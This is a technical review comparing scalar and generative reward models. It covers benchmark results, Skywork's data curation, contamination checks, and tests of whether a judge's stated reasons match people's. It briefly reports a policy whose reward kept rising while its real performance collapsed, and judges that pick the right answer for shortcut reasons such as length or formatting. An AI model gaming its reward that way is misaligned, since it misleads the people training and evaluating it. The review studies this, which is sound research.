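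The top models scored only about 75%, and the test format affected scores more than the choice of top model did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it chose among the responses and 40.8% when it rated them one at a time, largely because it often gave several responses the same rating. Some judges trained on pairs couldn't do the task. One of them, Skywork-Critic, returned an unusable answer 68.8% of the time when asked to choose from four responses, so its 25.1% score mostly reflects formatting errors.

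Huang and colleagues also planted factual errors and harmful statements at different points in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o missed more of them as responses got longer, especially those in the middle. A scalar Skywork model was less affected by length, but it was best at catching errors near the end. This comparison covers only one model of each kind, so the pattern may not hold for others, but anyone building a system to judge long reports should test for it.

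RMGAP tests whether a reward model adapts to what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that it fits best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, and a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt comes in three phrasings.

Even the best models put the right response first in only about half of the cases. They differed far more in consistency, the share of cases in which all three phrasings produced the same ranking of the four responses. The best scalar model was consistent in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four responses at once, was just as accurate but consistent in only 16%. The measure is strict, since swapping third and fourth place counts as a failure. The generative models that Zhou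 and Li tested were general language models with a judging prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about judges trained with verifiable rewards. Language models also wrote all of the responses and the tailored prompts, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

### A protocol for a fair test

1. Choose benchmarks that resemble the intended use. PPE's votes suit general chat, while JudgeBench and PPE's checkable questions suit tasks with right answers. Add RM-Bench in every case and report its hard score separately.
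2. Collect about 400 pairs of responses from the policy you intend to train, and have people label them. At 75% accuracy, this gives a margin of error of about four points either way.
3. Run every model yourself on the same items, including the scalar baseline. Don't copy its score from another paper.
4. Show each pair to a pairwise judge in both orders. Report the average accuracy, for comparison with scalar models, and the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders.
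5. State how many responses the judge sees at once and what score chance would give.
6. Report results for a single judgment first. If you also report a vote, give the number of judgments and the tokens used.
7. Decide before the test how to score ties and unreadable outputs, and report how often each occurs.
8. Look at the weakest category as well as the average, and treat differences within the margin of error as ties.
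9. If the reward model is for policy training, run a short training trial with each of the two or three best candidates, and compare the resulting policies on tests that none of those reward models grades.

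## Comparing the two kinds on accuracy

Rankings of reward models can't show which kind is more accurate, because the ranked models also differ in training data, size and starting model. Two papers published two months apart in 2025 show how misleading these rankings can be.

### Two rankings with opposite winners

Chen and colleagues compared RM-R1 with other reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Their best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 across the three benchmarks. The best scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 78.8 with more than twice as many parameters. They present this as evidence that reward models benefit from reasoning before they judge.

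Two months later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight scalar models with at most 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares some of them with RM-R1 and BR-RM, the two-pass judge by Jiao and colleagues.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
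| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| BR-RM, 8B | Generative | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM, 14B | Generative | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B, extra data | Scalar | 97.8 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 |

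On this average, a scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters beats the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1.

RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it is 13 points ahead. INF-ORM scores higher on the other two benchmarks. Within RM-Bench, most of the lead comes from mathematics (91.8 against 65.6) and code (74.1 against 56.8), while the two models score almost the same on safety.

INF-ORM's training data was probably also worst in mathematics and code. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), that data is a version of Skywork's 2024 collection of 80,000 pairs with a strength added to each preference. Chen's team had discarded pairs from the same collection because of the telltale formatting marker, and those pairs were mainly mathematics and code. The team also added 18,000 mathematics and code pairs from other sources. Some of RM-R1's lead therefore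 probably comes from cleaner data.

The size of RM-R1's average lead over INF-ORM is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues list INF-ORM at 75.4 on RM-Bench instead of 70.9, which would cut the lead from 2.7 points to 1.2.

The other scalar models in such tables don't add much independent evidence. Liu's team found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench shared a starting model or had trained on very similar data, so their scores reflect the limits of that data as much as those of scalar models.

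Skywork-Reward-V2 still scored well in 2026. In March, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reported that the Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduced a table of RM-Bench scores with the same family at the top, though that table covers mostly scalar models. The newer generative designs still score lower on RM-Bench. For example, RIGHTDIFF (2026) scores 76.1 with 8 billion parameters.

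### How Skywork built its training data

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and label quality varied widely. The team cleaned the data in two stages.

The first stage had eight rounds. In each round:

1. People checked the labels of a small set of pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves.
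2. The team trained a Bradley-Terry model on labels from language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. A program looked for new pairs resembling the ones the model found difficult.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The number of new pairs depended on how badly the model did. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct preference, the program retrieved

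$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model got wrong brought in eight similar ones. A pair it got right with a probability of 0.6 brought in four, and one at 0.9 brought in one.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team trained another reward model on the human-checked labels alone. The team kept a pair if this model agreed with the original label and either the best first-stage model or the language models did too. This left 26 million pairs. The highest-scoring experimental version was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

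Most of the improvement depended on the human labels. The team measured average benchmark accuracy after eight rounds of the first stage under four treatments of the data:

| Treatment of the pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 83.0 |

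Adding more public data helped little. A model trained on all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single one.

How people checked the labels also mattered. In a separate test, labels checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on the task and on what a good response needed, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the data over about nine months, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair.

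Generative judges also contributed a good deal to Skywork's scalar models. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both with web search, labelled the data in the final rounds. The scalar models write no reasoning when they score a response, but they learned from judgments that other models reached by reasoning and looking things up.

Liu's team compared the scalar model with these labellers acting as a single judge. The labellers averaged 86.0 over seven benchmarks, and the best scalar model averaged 88.6. The labellers scored higher on PPE's checkable questions (89.6 against 87.2) and on JudgeBench (87.8 against 83.4), but the scalar model scored higher on the other five. A scalar model can evidently learn most of the judging ability of a group of strong judges, but the group is still more accurate on difficult questions with right answers.

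### The gap between the Llama and Qwen versions

The headline scores come from a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Qwen3 8B scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, 10.2 points below the Llama version. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the richer style, the Qwen version scored 70.1 and the Llama version 86.5.

Llama 3.1 8B was unusually well suited to this data, and it's unclear why. Llama models don't have this advantage in general, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama version scored 81.1, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version (81.6). Gemma 2 9B scored 86.1 after training on the same data. Another model of this size trained with the same recipe should score in the low or middle eighties on RM-Bench.

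The Qwen3 version also makes a better comparison with generative judges, because Jiao's smaller BR-RM started from a Qwen3 model of the same size. BR-RM is 2.4 points ahead on RM-Bench, although it trained on far fewer pairs. The scalar model is 2.7 points ahead on RewardBench and 9.4 on RMB. The two models differ in both data and design, but the RM-Bench result suggests that a very large dataset doesn't fully replace reasoning on that benchmark. The RMB gap is harder to interpret because language models labelled both RMB and much of Skywork's data.

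### Could the benchmarks have leaked into the data?

Scores as high as 96.0 could reflect contamination, meaning that benchmark items or close copies of them were in the training data. Skywork's data has had this problem before, and the second release of its 2024 collection removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Liu and colleagues removed every pair in the new data that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for matches as short as five, this time in the responses as well as the prompts. Common phrases produce many false matches at that length, so they used a large Qwen model to review the matches and found no real contamination.

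This check is more careful than what most reward-model papers report, but the team that built the models also ran the search, and a search for shared words can miss a paraphrased question. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out that language models wrote much of the text in RewardBench and RM-Bench. Training data written by the same models could share patterns with the benchmarks without sharing any particular item.

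On a private set of human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version. Its 6.9-point lead over GPT-4o is much smaller than its lead of almost 20 points on the public benchmark RM-Bench, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because disagreement among people limits any model's score on the private set. The private result still makes it unlikely that contamination explains the whole improvement.

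Generative judges inherit the same problem from their starting models. Wang and colleagues, who trained judges on human critiques, warn that contamination is especially serious for the Qwen2.5 models. RM-R1 is built on Qwen2.5, and RM-Bench takes its mathematics problems from MATH, which has been public for years. A judge that has memorized a problem's solution can use it in its reasoning.

### What better data does for a scalar model

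Several teams have trained the same starting model on different preference data. These comparisons show the effect of data with the design held fixed:

| Starting model of the scalar reward model | RM-Bench with Skywork's 2024 data | RM-Bench with better data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 92.8 (Skywork, 26 million pairs) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 | 86.1 (Skywork, 26 million pairs) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 79.9 (HelpSteer3, English) |
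| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 82.4 (HelpSteer3, multilingual) |

The Gemma row combines a result from *Patterning in Practice* with one from Liu's team, so the training settings may differ. Even so, the gains range from 6 to 28 points. The gains with HelpSteer3-Preference took about 40,000 human-labelled pairs, half as many as the older collection contains, so label quality seems to matter more than quantity.

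The improvement was especially large in mathematics. The scalar model based on Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.3% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions after training on the older Skywork data and 84.5% after training on the English part of HelpSteer3. The standard 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, built without DeepSeek's reasoning data, scored 80.2%, so a scalar model trained on good data can outscore a judge that reasons, even in mathematics.

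### What reasoning adds on the same data

In two studies, Nvidia researchers trained both kinds of model on the same data. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3-Preference, compared a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model with a 49-billion-parameter generative one. The generative model writes a critique of a response and then scores it, and the team trained it with a method similar to DeepSeek-GRM's.

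The two reward models in this comparison still have different starting models. The scalar one starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team first tried to build the generative one from the same model, but failed and switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that had already learned to reason at length. The generative model is therefore smaller but has had more training on reasoning.

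In the second study, *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use models that judge whether one response satisfies a stated principle, rather than which of two responses is better. DeepSeek V3 extracted the principles and answers from annotators' written remarks. For example, it might turn a remark that some code would be better with comments into "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of that response had raised something similar. This left around 100,000 of about 1.2 million extracted principles, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions.

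The fast version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, answers immediately. Its score is

$$r=\ln P(\text{Yes})-\ln P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The researchers call this a scalar model because it needs only one token of output, but it keeps the language model's output layer, so its design is closer to the verifier from *Generative Verifiers* that answered without writing out a verification first. The researchers trained the slow version, which is based on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, with GRPO. It computes the score the same way, but reasons first.

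The table gives the scalar (or fast) model's accuracy first and the generative model's second. The first four result columns cover the parts of RM-Bench.

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 → 69.9 | 74.1 → 91.2 | 63.7 → 73.9 | 93.8 → 92.0 | 77.3 → 81.7 | 68.6 → 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 75.4 → 73.6 | 84.5 → 92.7 | 69.3 → 74.7 | 90.4 → 90.4 | 79.9 → 82.8 | 73.7 → 73.4 |
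| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.2 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 91.9 | 66.8 → 74.7 | 94.1 → 92.9 | 82.4 → 84.2 | 69.4 → 72.3 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 73.6 → 73.7 | 82.7 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 75.0 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 78.5 → 82.7 | 68.9 → 75.1 |
| RLBFF principles | 85.3 → 80.4 | 81.9 → 92.0 | 70.4 → 77.0 | 96.9 → 95.5 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 76.3 → 81.4 |

The generative model is consistently ahead of the scalar model in mathematics, by 8 to 17 points, and in code, by 5 to 10. It is level or slightly behind on safety, and in chat it ranges from level to 9 points behind. Its overall lead on RM-Bench is 2 to 4 points. The chat figures come from only 129 prompts, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance, but four of the five chat comparisons favour the scalar model.

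The generative models' mathematics scores vary little with the preference data, from 91.2 to 92.7, while the scalar models' scores range from 74.1 to 84.5. The DeepSeek-based RM-R1, trained on different data from the others, scores 91.8. The ability to solve the problems seems to come from the starting model, which had learned to reason before it was trained to judge. The scalar models didn't start from a reasoning model, so these comparisons overstate what generative judging adds by itself.

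In the RLBFF study, changing the labels helped more than adding reasoning. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses scored 78.5 on RM-Bench. Switching to principle-based labels raised this to 83.6, and adding reasoning raised it to 86.2. On JudgeBench, the same two changes added 7.4 and 5.1 points.

Part of the first gain comes from extra information at test time, though. The researchers gave the model a suitable principle for each category of the benchmark, which a Bradley-Terry model can't use. When they used the principle "accuracy of information" every time, the fast version's scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench.

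### A benchmark on which scalar models win

RLBFF also introduces PrincipleBench, which contains 487 pairs of responses. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The principles cover clarity, accuracy, relevance, repetition, missing information, unmet requirements and use of the right language.

The fast version scored 91.6% and the reasoning version 83.8%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5%. The lowest-scoring of the four scalar models, at 87.5%, scored higher than every generative model. The DeepSeek-based RM-R1 scored 73.9%, partly because a pairwise judge had to pick the better response in both orders of presentation.

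Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity, because they learned to reason on mathematics and code. This fits the results for relevance, where the fast version scored 94.9% and the reasoning version 79.7%. But the reasoning version also scored lower on accuracy, at 84.0% against 89.4%, where attention to correctness should have helped. Long reasoning may instead lead the judge to find faults in both responses, obscuring a difference that people notice at once. Nobody has tested that explanation on this benchmark.

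### RM-R1 against a model that only answers

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same preference pairs as RM-R1, but taught it to output only the letter of the better response.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Average | RMB | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| Answers only, all pairs | 77.4 | 65.9 | 75.4 | 90.9 |
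| Written judgments first, then answers only | 77.8 | 65.4 | 76.7 | 91.2 |
| Written judgments only, 9,000 pairs | 79.2 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| Answers only, 9,000 pairs | 76.6 | 66.9 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

RM-R1 scores an average of 3.8 points higher than the answer-only model, with leads of 0.5 on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. More labels didn't close the gap on RMB, where the answer-only model scored slightly lower with all the pairs than with 9,000.

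Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, the answer-only model keeps its output layer, reads both responses at once and learns to produce one letter, so it can be sensitive to their order. INF-ORM, a scalar model, scored 70.5 on RMB, well above the answer-only model's 65.9, although it also had a different starting model and more parameters. The experiment shows that this judge benefits from writing its reasoning, but not that it would beat a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

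RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across everyday requests, so the large gain there doesn't fit the idea that reasoning helps only with mathematics and code. Part of the gain may come from the teacher models, since Claude wrote most of the judgments that RM-R1 imitated, and its judgments emphasized safety. The answer-only model wasn't trained on those judgments. RM-R1's advantage over INF-ORM on RMB is also confined to harmlessness, where it scored 80.9% and INF-ORM scored 76.7%. INF-ORM was slightly ahead on helpfulness.

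But the judge apparently has to write out its criteria for each request to benefit from having learned them from the teachers. A model trained first on the written judgments and then to give only the answer scored 65.4 on RMB, while one trained only on the written judgments scored 72.0.

### Fourteen domains

The widest comparison, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), tests how well four kinds of verifier recognise correct answers across 14 domains. Two are discriminative, meaning they output a score without writing anything, and two are generative. Each pair has an outcome model, which judges the solution by its final answer, and a process model, which scores each intermediate step.

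The generative outcome model was the most reliable, with significant gains in every domain. The two discriminative models performed about equally well, and the generative process model wasn't competitive.

Most earlier evidence for the generative advantage came from mathematics, and this result extends it to other areas. It also shows that some ways of generating text don't help. Judging step by step gives a model many chances to go wrong. If it judged each of 20 steps correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 20 right only 67% of the time.

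The study measures how well a model finds a correct solution, which is a different skill from predicting which of two acceptable responses people prefer. Its results therefore don't conflict with the scalar models' lead in chat or on PrincipleBench.

### Why each kind is ahead where it is

A generative judge can do more computation on a difficult question. It can solve an equation, trace a program or compare a claim with a requirement, and it can use each written step in the next one. A scalar model does a fixed amount of computation for every response, so it has to recognise a wrong answer without working through the problem.

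Reasoning is less useful when the judge lacks a fact. JudgeBench shows this well, because it separates knowledge questions from reasoning. Converting the published percentages into numbers of correct pairs gives:

| Questions (number of pairs) | Skywork-V2 Llama 8B with extra data, scalar | RLBFF 32B, generative | o3-mini at high effort, generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (154) | 123 | 115 | 104 |
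| Reasoning (98) | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Mathematics (56) | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Coding (42) | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| All (350) | 286 | 285 | 283 |

The totals are practically equal, but the scalar model is ahead on knowledge and the generative models are ahead on reasoning and coding. Liu and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is ahead overall, by 86.2 to 83.4, because they weight the four categories equally, so 42 coding pairs count as much as 154 knowledge pairs. Weighting every pair equally, as JudgeBench does, removes that lead. The comparison still somewhat disadvantages o3-mini, which had to choose correctly with the two responses in both orders.

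Skywork's data fits this pattern. About 40% of it is requests for information, and annotators had to use a search engine to check facts. Only 2.2% is classed as reasoning. The scalar model therefore had many examples of accurate answers to learn from, but few of step-by-step logic.

A scalar model can also learn from far more data, because its training only has to process each response once. RM-R1's reinforcement learning used 64,000 pairs with seven written judgments each, or 448,000 in total. The same procedure on Skywork's 26 million pairs would need 182 million judgments, each up to thousands of tokens long.

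Generative models may handle mixed data better. On RM-Bench, the scalar model trained on all of HelpSteer3 scored lower than those trained on the English or the multilingual part alone. The English and multilingual annotators worked for different companies and may have had different preferences, which a single score would have to average. On JudgeBench, combining the data lowered the scalar model's best score by 4.8 points and raised the generative model's by 1.7. But on RM-Bench, it also lowered the generative model's best score, by 1.5 points.

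### When to add reasoning and when to improve the data

Improving the data should come before adding reasoning if the labels are noisy, the labels come from a single source or formatting reveals the answer. On RM-Bench, replacing the older Skywork data raised scalar models by 6 to 28 points, while reasoning added 2 to 4 points on the same data. In an early version of Liu's project, about 290,000 curated pairs, rather than 26 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model to beat the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM.

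Reasoning is worth adding when the main errors are in mathematics, code or logic, and when the starting model can solve the problems it has to judge. Jiao and colleagues conclude from the RM-R1 models that reasoning judges need at least 14 billion parameters, since the 7-billion-parameter ones do no better than older scalar models. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge is a counterexample. It started from Qwen3, which was already better at reasoning, so the starting model's ability is probably a better guide than its size to whether adding reasoning will help.

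Before training a generative judge, a builder can estimate whether it would fix the current scalar model's errors. They can have the proposed starting model answer the prompts from a few hundred pairs that the scalar model gets wrong. If it often reaches the correct answer, a generative judge can probably correct many of those errors. If the errors mostly involve missing facts, tone or clarity, collecting more labels and checking them more carefully is the safer choice.

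The matched comparisons give little reason to expect that reasoning improves accuracy on general chat and safety. The main exception is RM-R1's gain on harmless responses, which may depend on the teacher. None of these studies trained a generative judge on Skywork's curated pairs, so it is unknown how much reasoning would improve accuracy when the training data is already very good.

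## Checking whether the explanation supports the verdict

Where reasoning adds little accuracy, as in general chat, the main argument for a generative judge is that people can read its explanation. Developers often call such a judge transparent, which can mean that readers can follow the rationale, that the rationale includes the reasons people would give, or that the rationale caused the verdict.

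*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that fits some of these meanings but not others. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A comforts the user and gives advice in a bulleted list. Response B explains the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks A, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. That explanation is easy to follow, though people would prefer A for its sympathy. It may still be accurate about the judge. If the bullets did decide the verdict, a reviewer can see the flaw from the rationale and correct it. If the judge had cited sympathy when the bullets decided the verdict, its rationale would look better, but the flaw would be harder to correct.

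### What scalar models offer instead

A scalar model writes no explanation, but its builders can split the score into named parts. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024, predicts ratings on 19 objectives, which include correctness, verbosity, honesty, safety and the readability of code. A small network reads the prompt and sets how much each rating counts:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{19} w_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

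Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, $r_i$ the rating on objective *i* and $w_i$ its weight. If the only objectives were correctness, rated 0.9 with a weight of 0.7, and safety, rated 0.5 with a weight of 0.3, the score would be 0.78.

These ratings for qualities such as correctness and safety determine the score, because the score is their weighted sum. A written rationale isn't guaranteed to determine the verdict. But a low correctness rating doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and nothing shows how the model arrived at the rating. A single safety rating can also hide differences in performance across types of risk. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that ArmoRM preferred the safe response in 90.5% of pairs in its best risk category, but in 76.4% of pairs about discrimination.

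Builders can also trace a scalar model's bias back to its training data. *Patterning in Practice* does this for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from Skywork's 2024 data to favour long, formatted responses. The researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and checked which errors rose and fell together. If the versions that do better on a training pair also do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help with hard comparisons. They weighted each of 74,508 pairs this way and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones.

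With the new weights, accuracy on easy comparisons dropped from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer more than twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and much of that cut came from the difference in length. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, they recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

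An experiment confirmed this causal explanation, and most studies of written rationales can't offer that kind of evidence. But the explanation applies to a tendency of the whole model, so a reviewer couldn't use it to learn why one particular response got a low score. The method also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the effects of the training pairs took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

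### Matching a judge's reasons with people's reasons

Most work on generative judges tests the second kind of transparency, whether the rationale includes the reasons people would give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with RationaleRM, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers started with the written explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators gave for their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped general remarks, and the researchers kept the items with three to seven points.

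The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. A second language model matches these reasons with the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad statement such as "B is more accurate" can't count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is

$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for item *k*, and $S_k$ adds up the matches, each worth between 0 and 1.

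One prompt asked for ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. People preferred response B. They noted that A never names Tips, uses hashtags, and has ads over 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 matched three of these four points, including the one against B. o3-mini matched none of them and instead praised B's emoji and clear labels. It also credited B for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking the length of either response.

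The two models are about equally accurate across the whole dataset, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. o3-mini also had one of the best JudgeBench scores of 2025, so a judge can apparently be excellent at finding right answers and still miss what people care about in an ordinary request.

The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4, but a perfect score is an unrealistic standard. When people gave seven reasons, a judge limited to five can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, and two careful people would also name somewhat different reasons. The ranking of the models is more useful to a builder than the level of the scores. Scores barely changed when another language model did the matching, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing items from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

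Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The RationaleRM experiments don't test for such behavior, and a judge that picks an ad because of its emoji has probably just learned a shortcut.

### How common spurious correctness is

Lai and colleagues, mostly from the company StepFun, apply a stricter pass-or-fail test to each correct verdict. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every preference pair, then checked whether the judge's rationale named the deciding factor in that explanation, such as a factual error. A vague statement that one response is more detailed doesn't pass. Correct verdicts that fail count as spurious.

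Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that pass the check gives the proportion of all verdicts that are right for the reference reason. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, that is 74.1% × 0.60, or 44.5%.

| Judge and training | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
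| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Training on verdicts alone made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but its reasons clearly worse. Its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets. The 8-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness hardly changed, falling 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and rising 1.3 and 2.2 points on the others. So this training doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, although RIGHTDIFF's 8-billion-parameter judge and the one in the RationaleRM experiments showed a similar decline.

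The same test shows a benefit of distillation that is hard to see from accuracy scores. On HelpSteer3, the standard 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 had a spurious correctness of 32.9%, compared with 50.7% for the DeepSeek-based version, which had no written judgments to imitate. Their accuracies were close, at 75.1% and 73.2%. The two versions also have different starting models, so the written judgments may not explain the whole gap.

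These figures are weakened because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also did the marking. It was one of the models tested, and its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was the lowest of any model, at 5.6%. The researchers had people repeat the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales, and agreement was high (F1 score of 0.90), which supports the marking but not the reference explanations.

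The references for RewardBench 2 and PPE are especially doubtful. Those datasets contain labels without explanations, so the researchers told Gemini which response had won and asked it to justify the result. If Gemini found no important difference, it had to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. Nobody knows why a Chatbot Arena user voted for a response, so Gemini's explanation is a plausible guess. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined comments that annotators had written, so those results deserve more trust.

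The share of correct verdicts found to have flawed critiques also depends on the method of comparison. Wang and colleagues, whose method RM-NLHF compares critiques with human ones, found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The R-Align test gives 12.4% for the same model and dataset. A builder can compare two judges on the same test, but a fixed limit such as 20% won't necessarily carry over to another test.

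### Two equally accurate judges and one policy

Lai and colleagues tested whether a judge's spurious correctness affects how well a policy trains with it, using two judges that agree with labels about equally often. RRM-32B is the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model by Guo and colleagues, and Qwen3-14B is a general model without special training as a judge.

| Test | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, spurious | Qwen3-14B, spurious |
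|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE votes | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The researchers trained a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each judge, using the same settings. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if its response won and was not much longer than the prepared one, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

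This comparison clearly shows that a judge can be disastrous without its label accuracy revealing it. It's weaker evidence that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the judges also differ in size, starting model and training. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, and the RewardBench 2 experiments with scalar models suggest that using the same family helps.

A second set of runs controls for most of these differences by using judges with the same starting model. The policy averaged 53.9 over eight tests before training. Afterwards it scored as follows:

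| Training of the judge | Policy trained with the 8B judge | Policy trained with the 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Rewarding the reasons improved the policy by 2.1 and 2.3 points over rewarding verdicts alone. Much of the gain came from WildBench and Arena Hard, two tests in which language models grade responses to open-ended requests. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the score of the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

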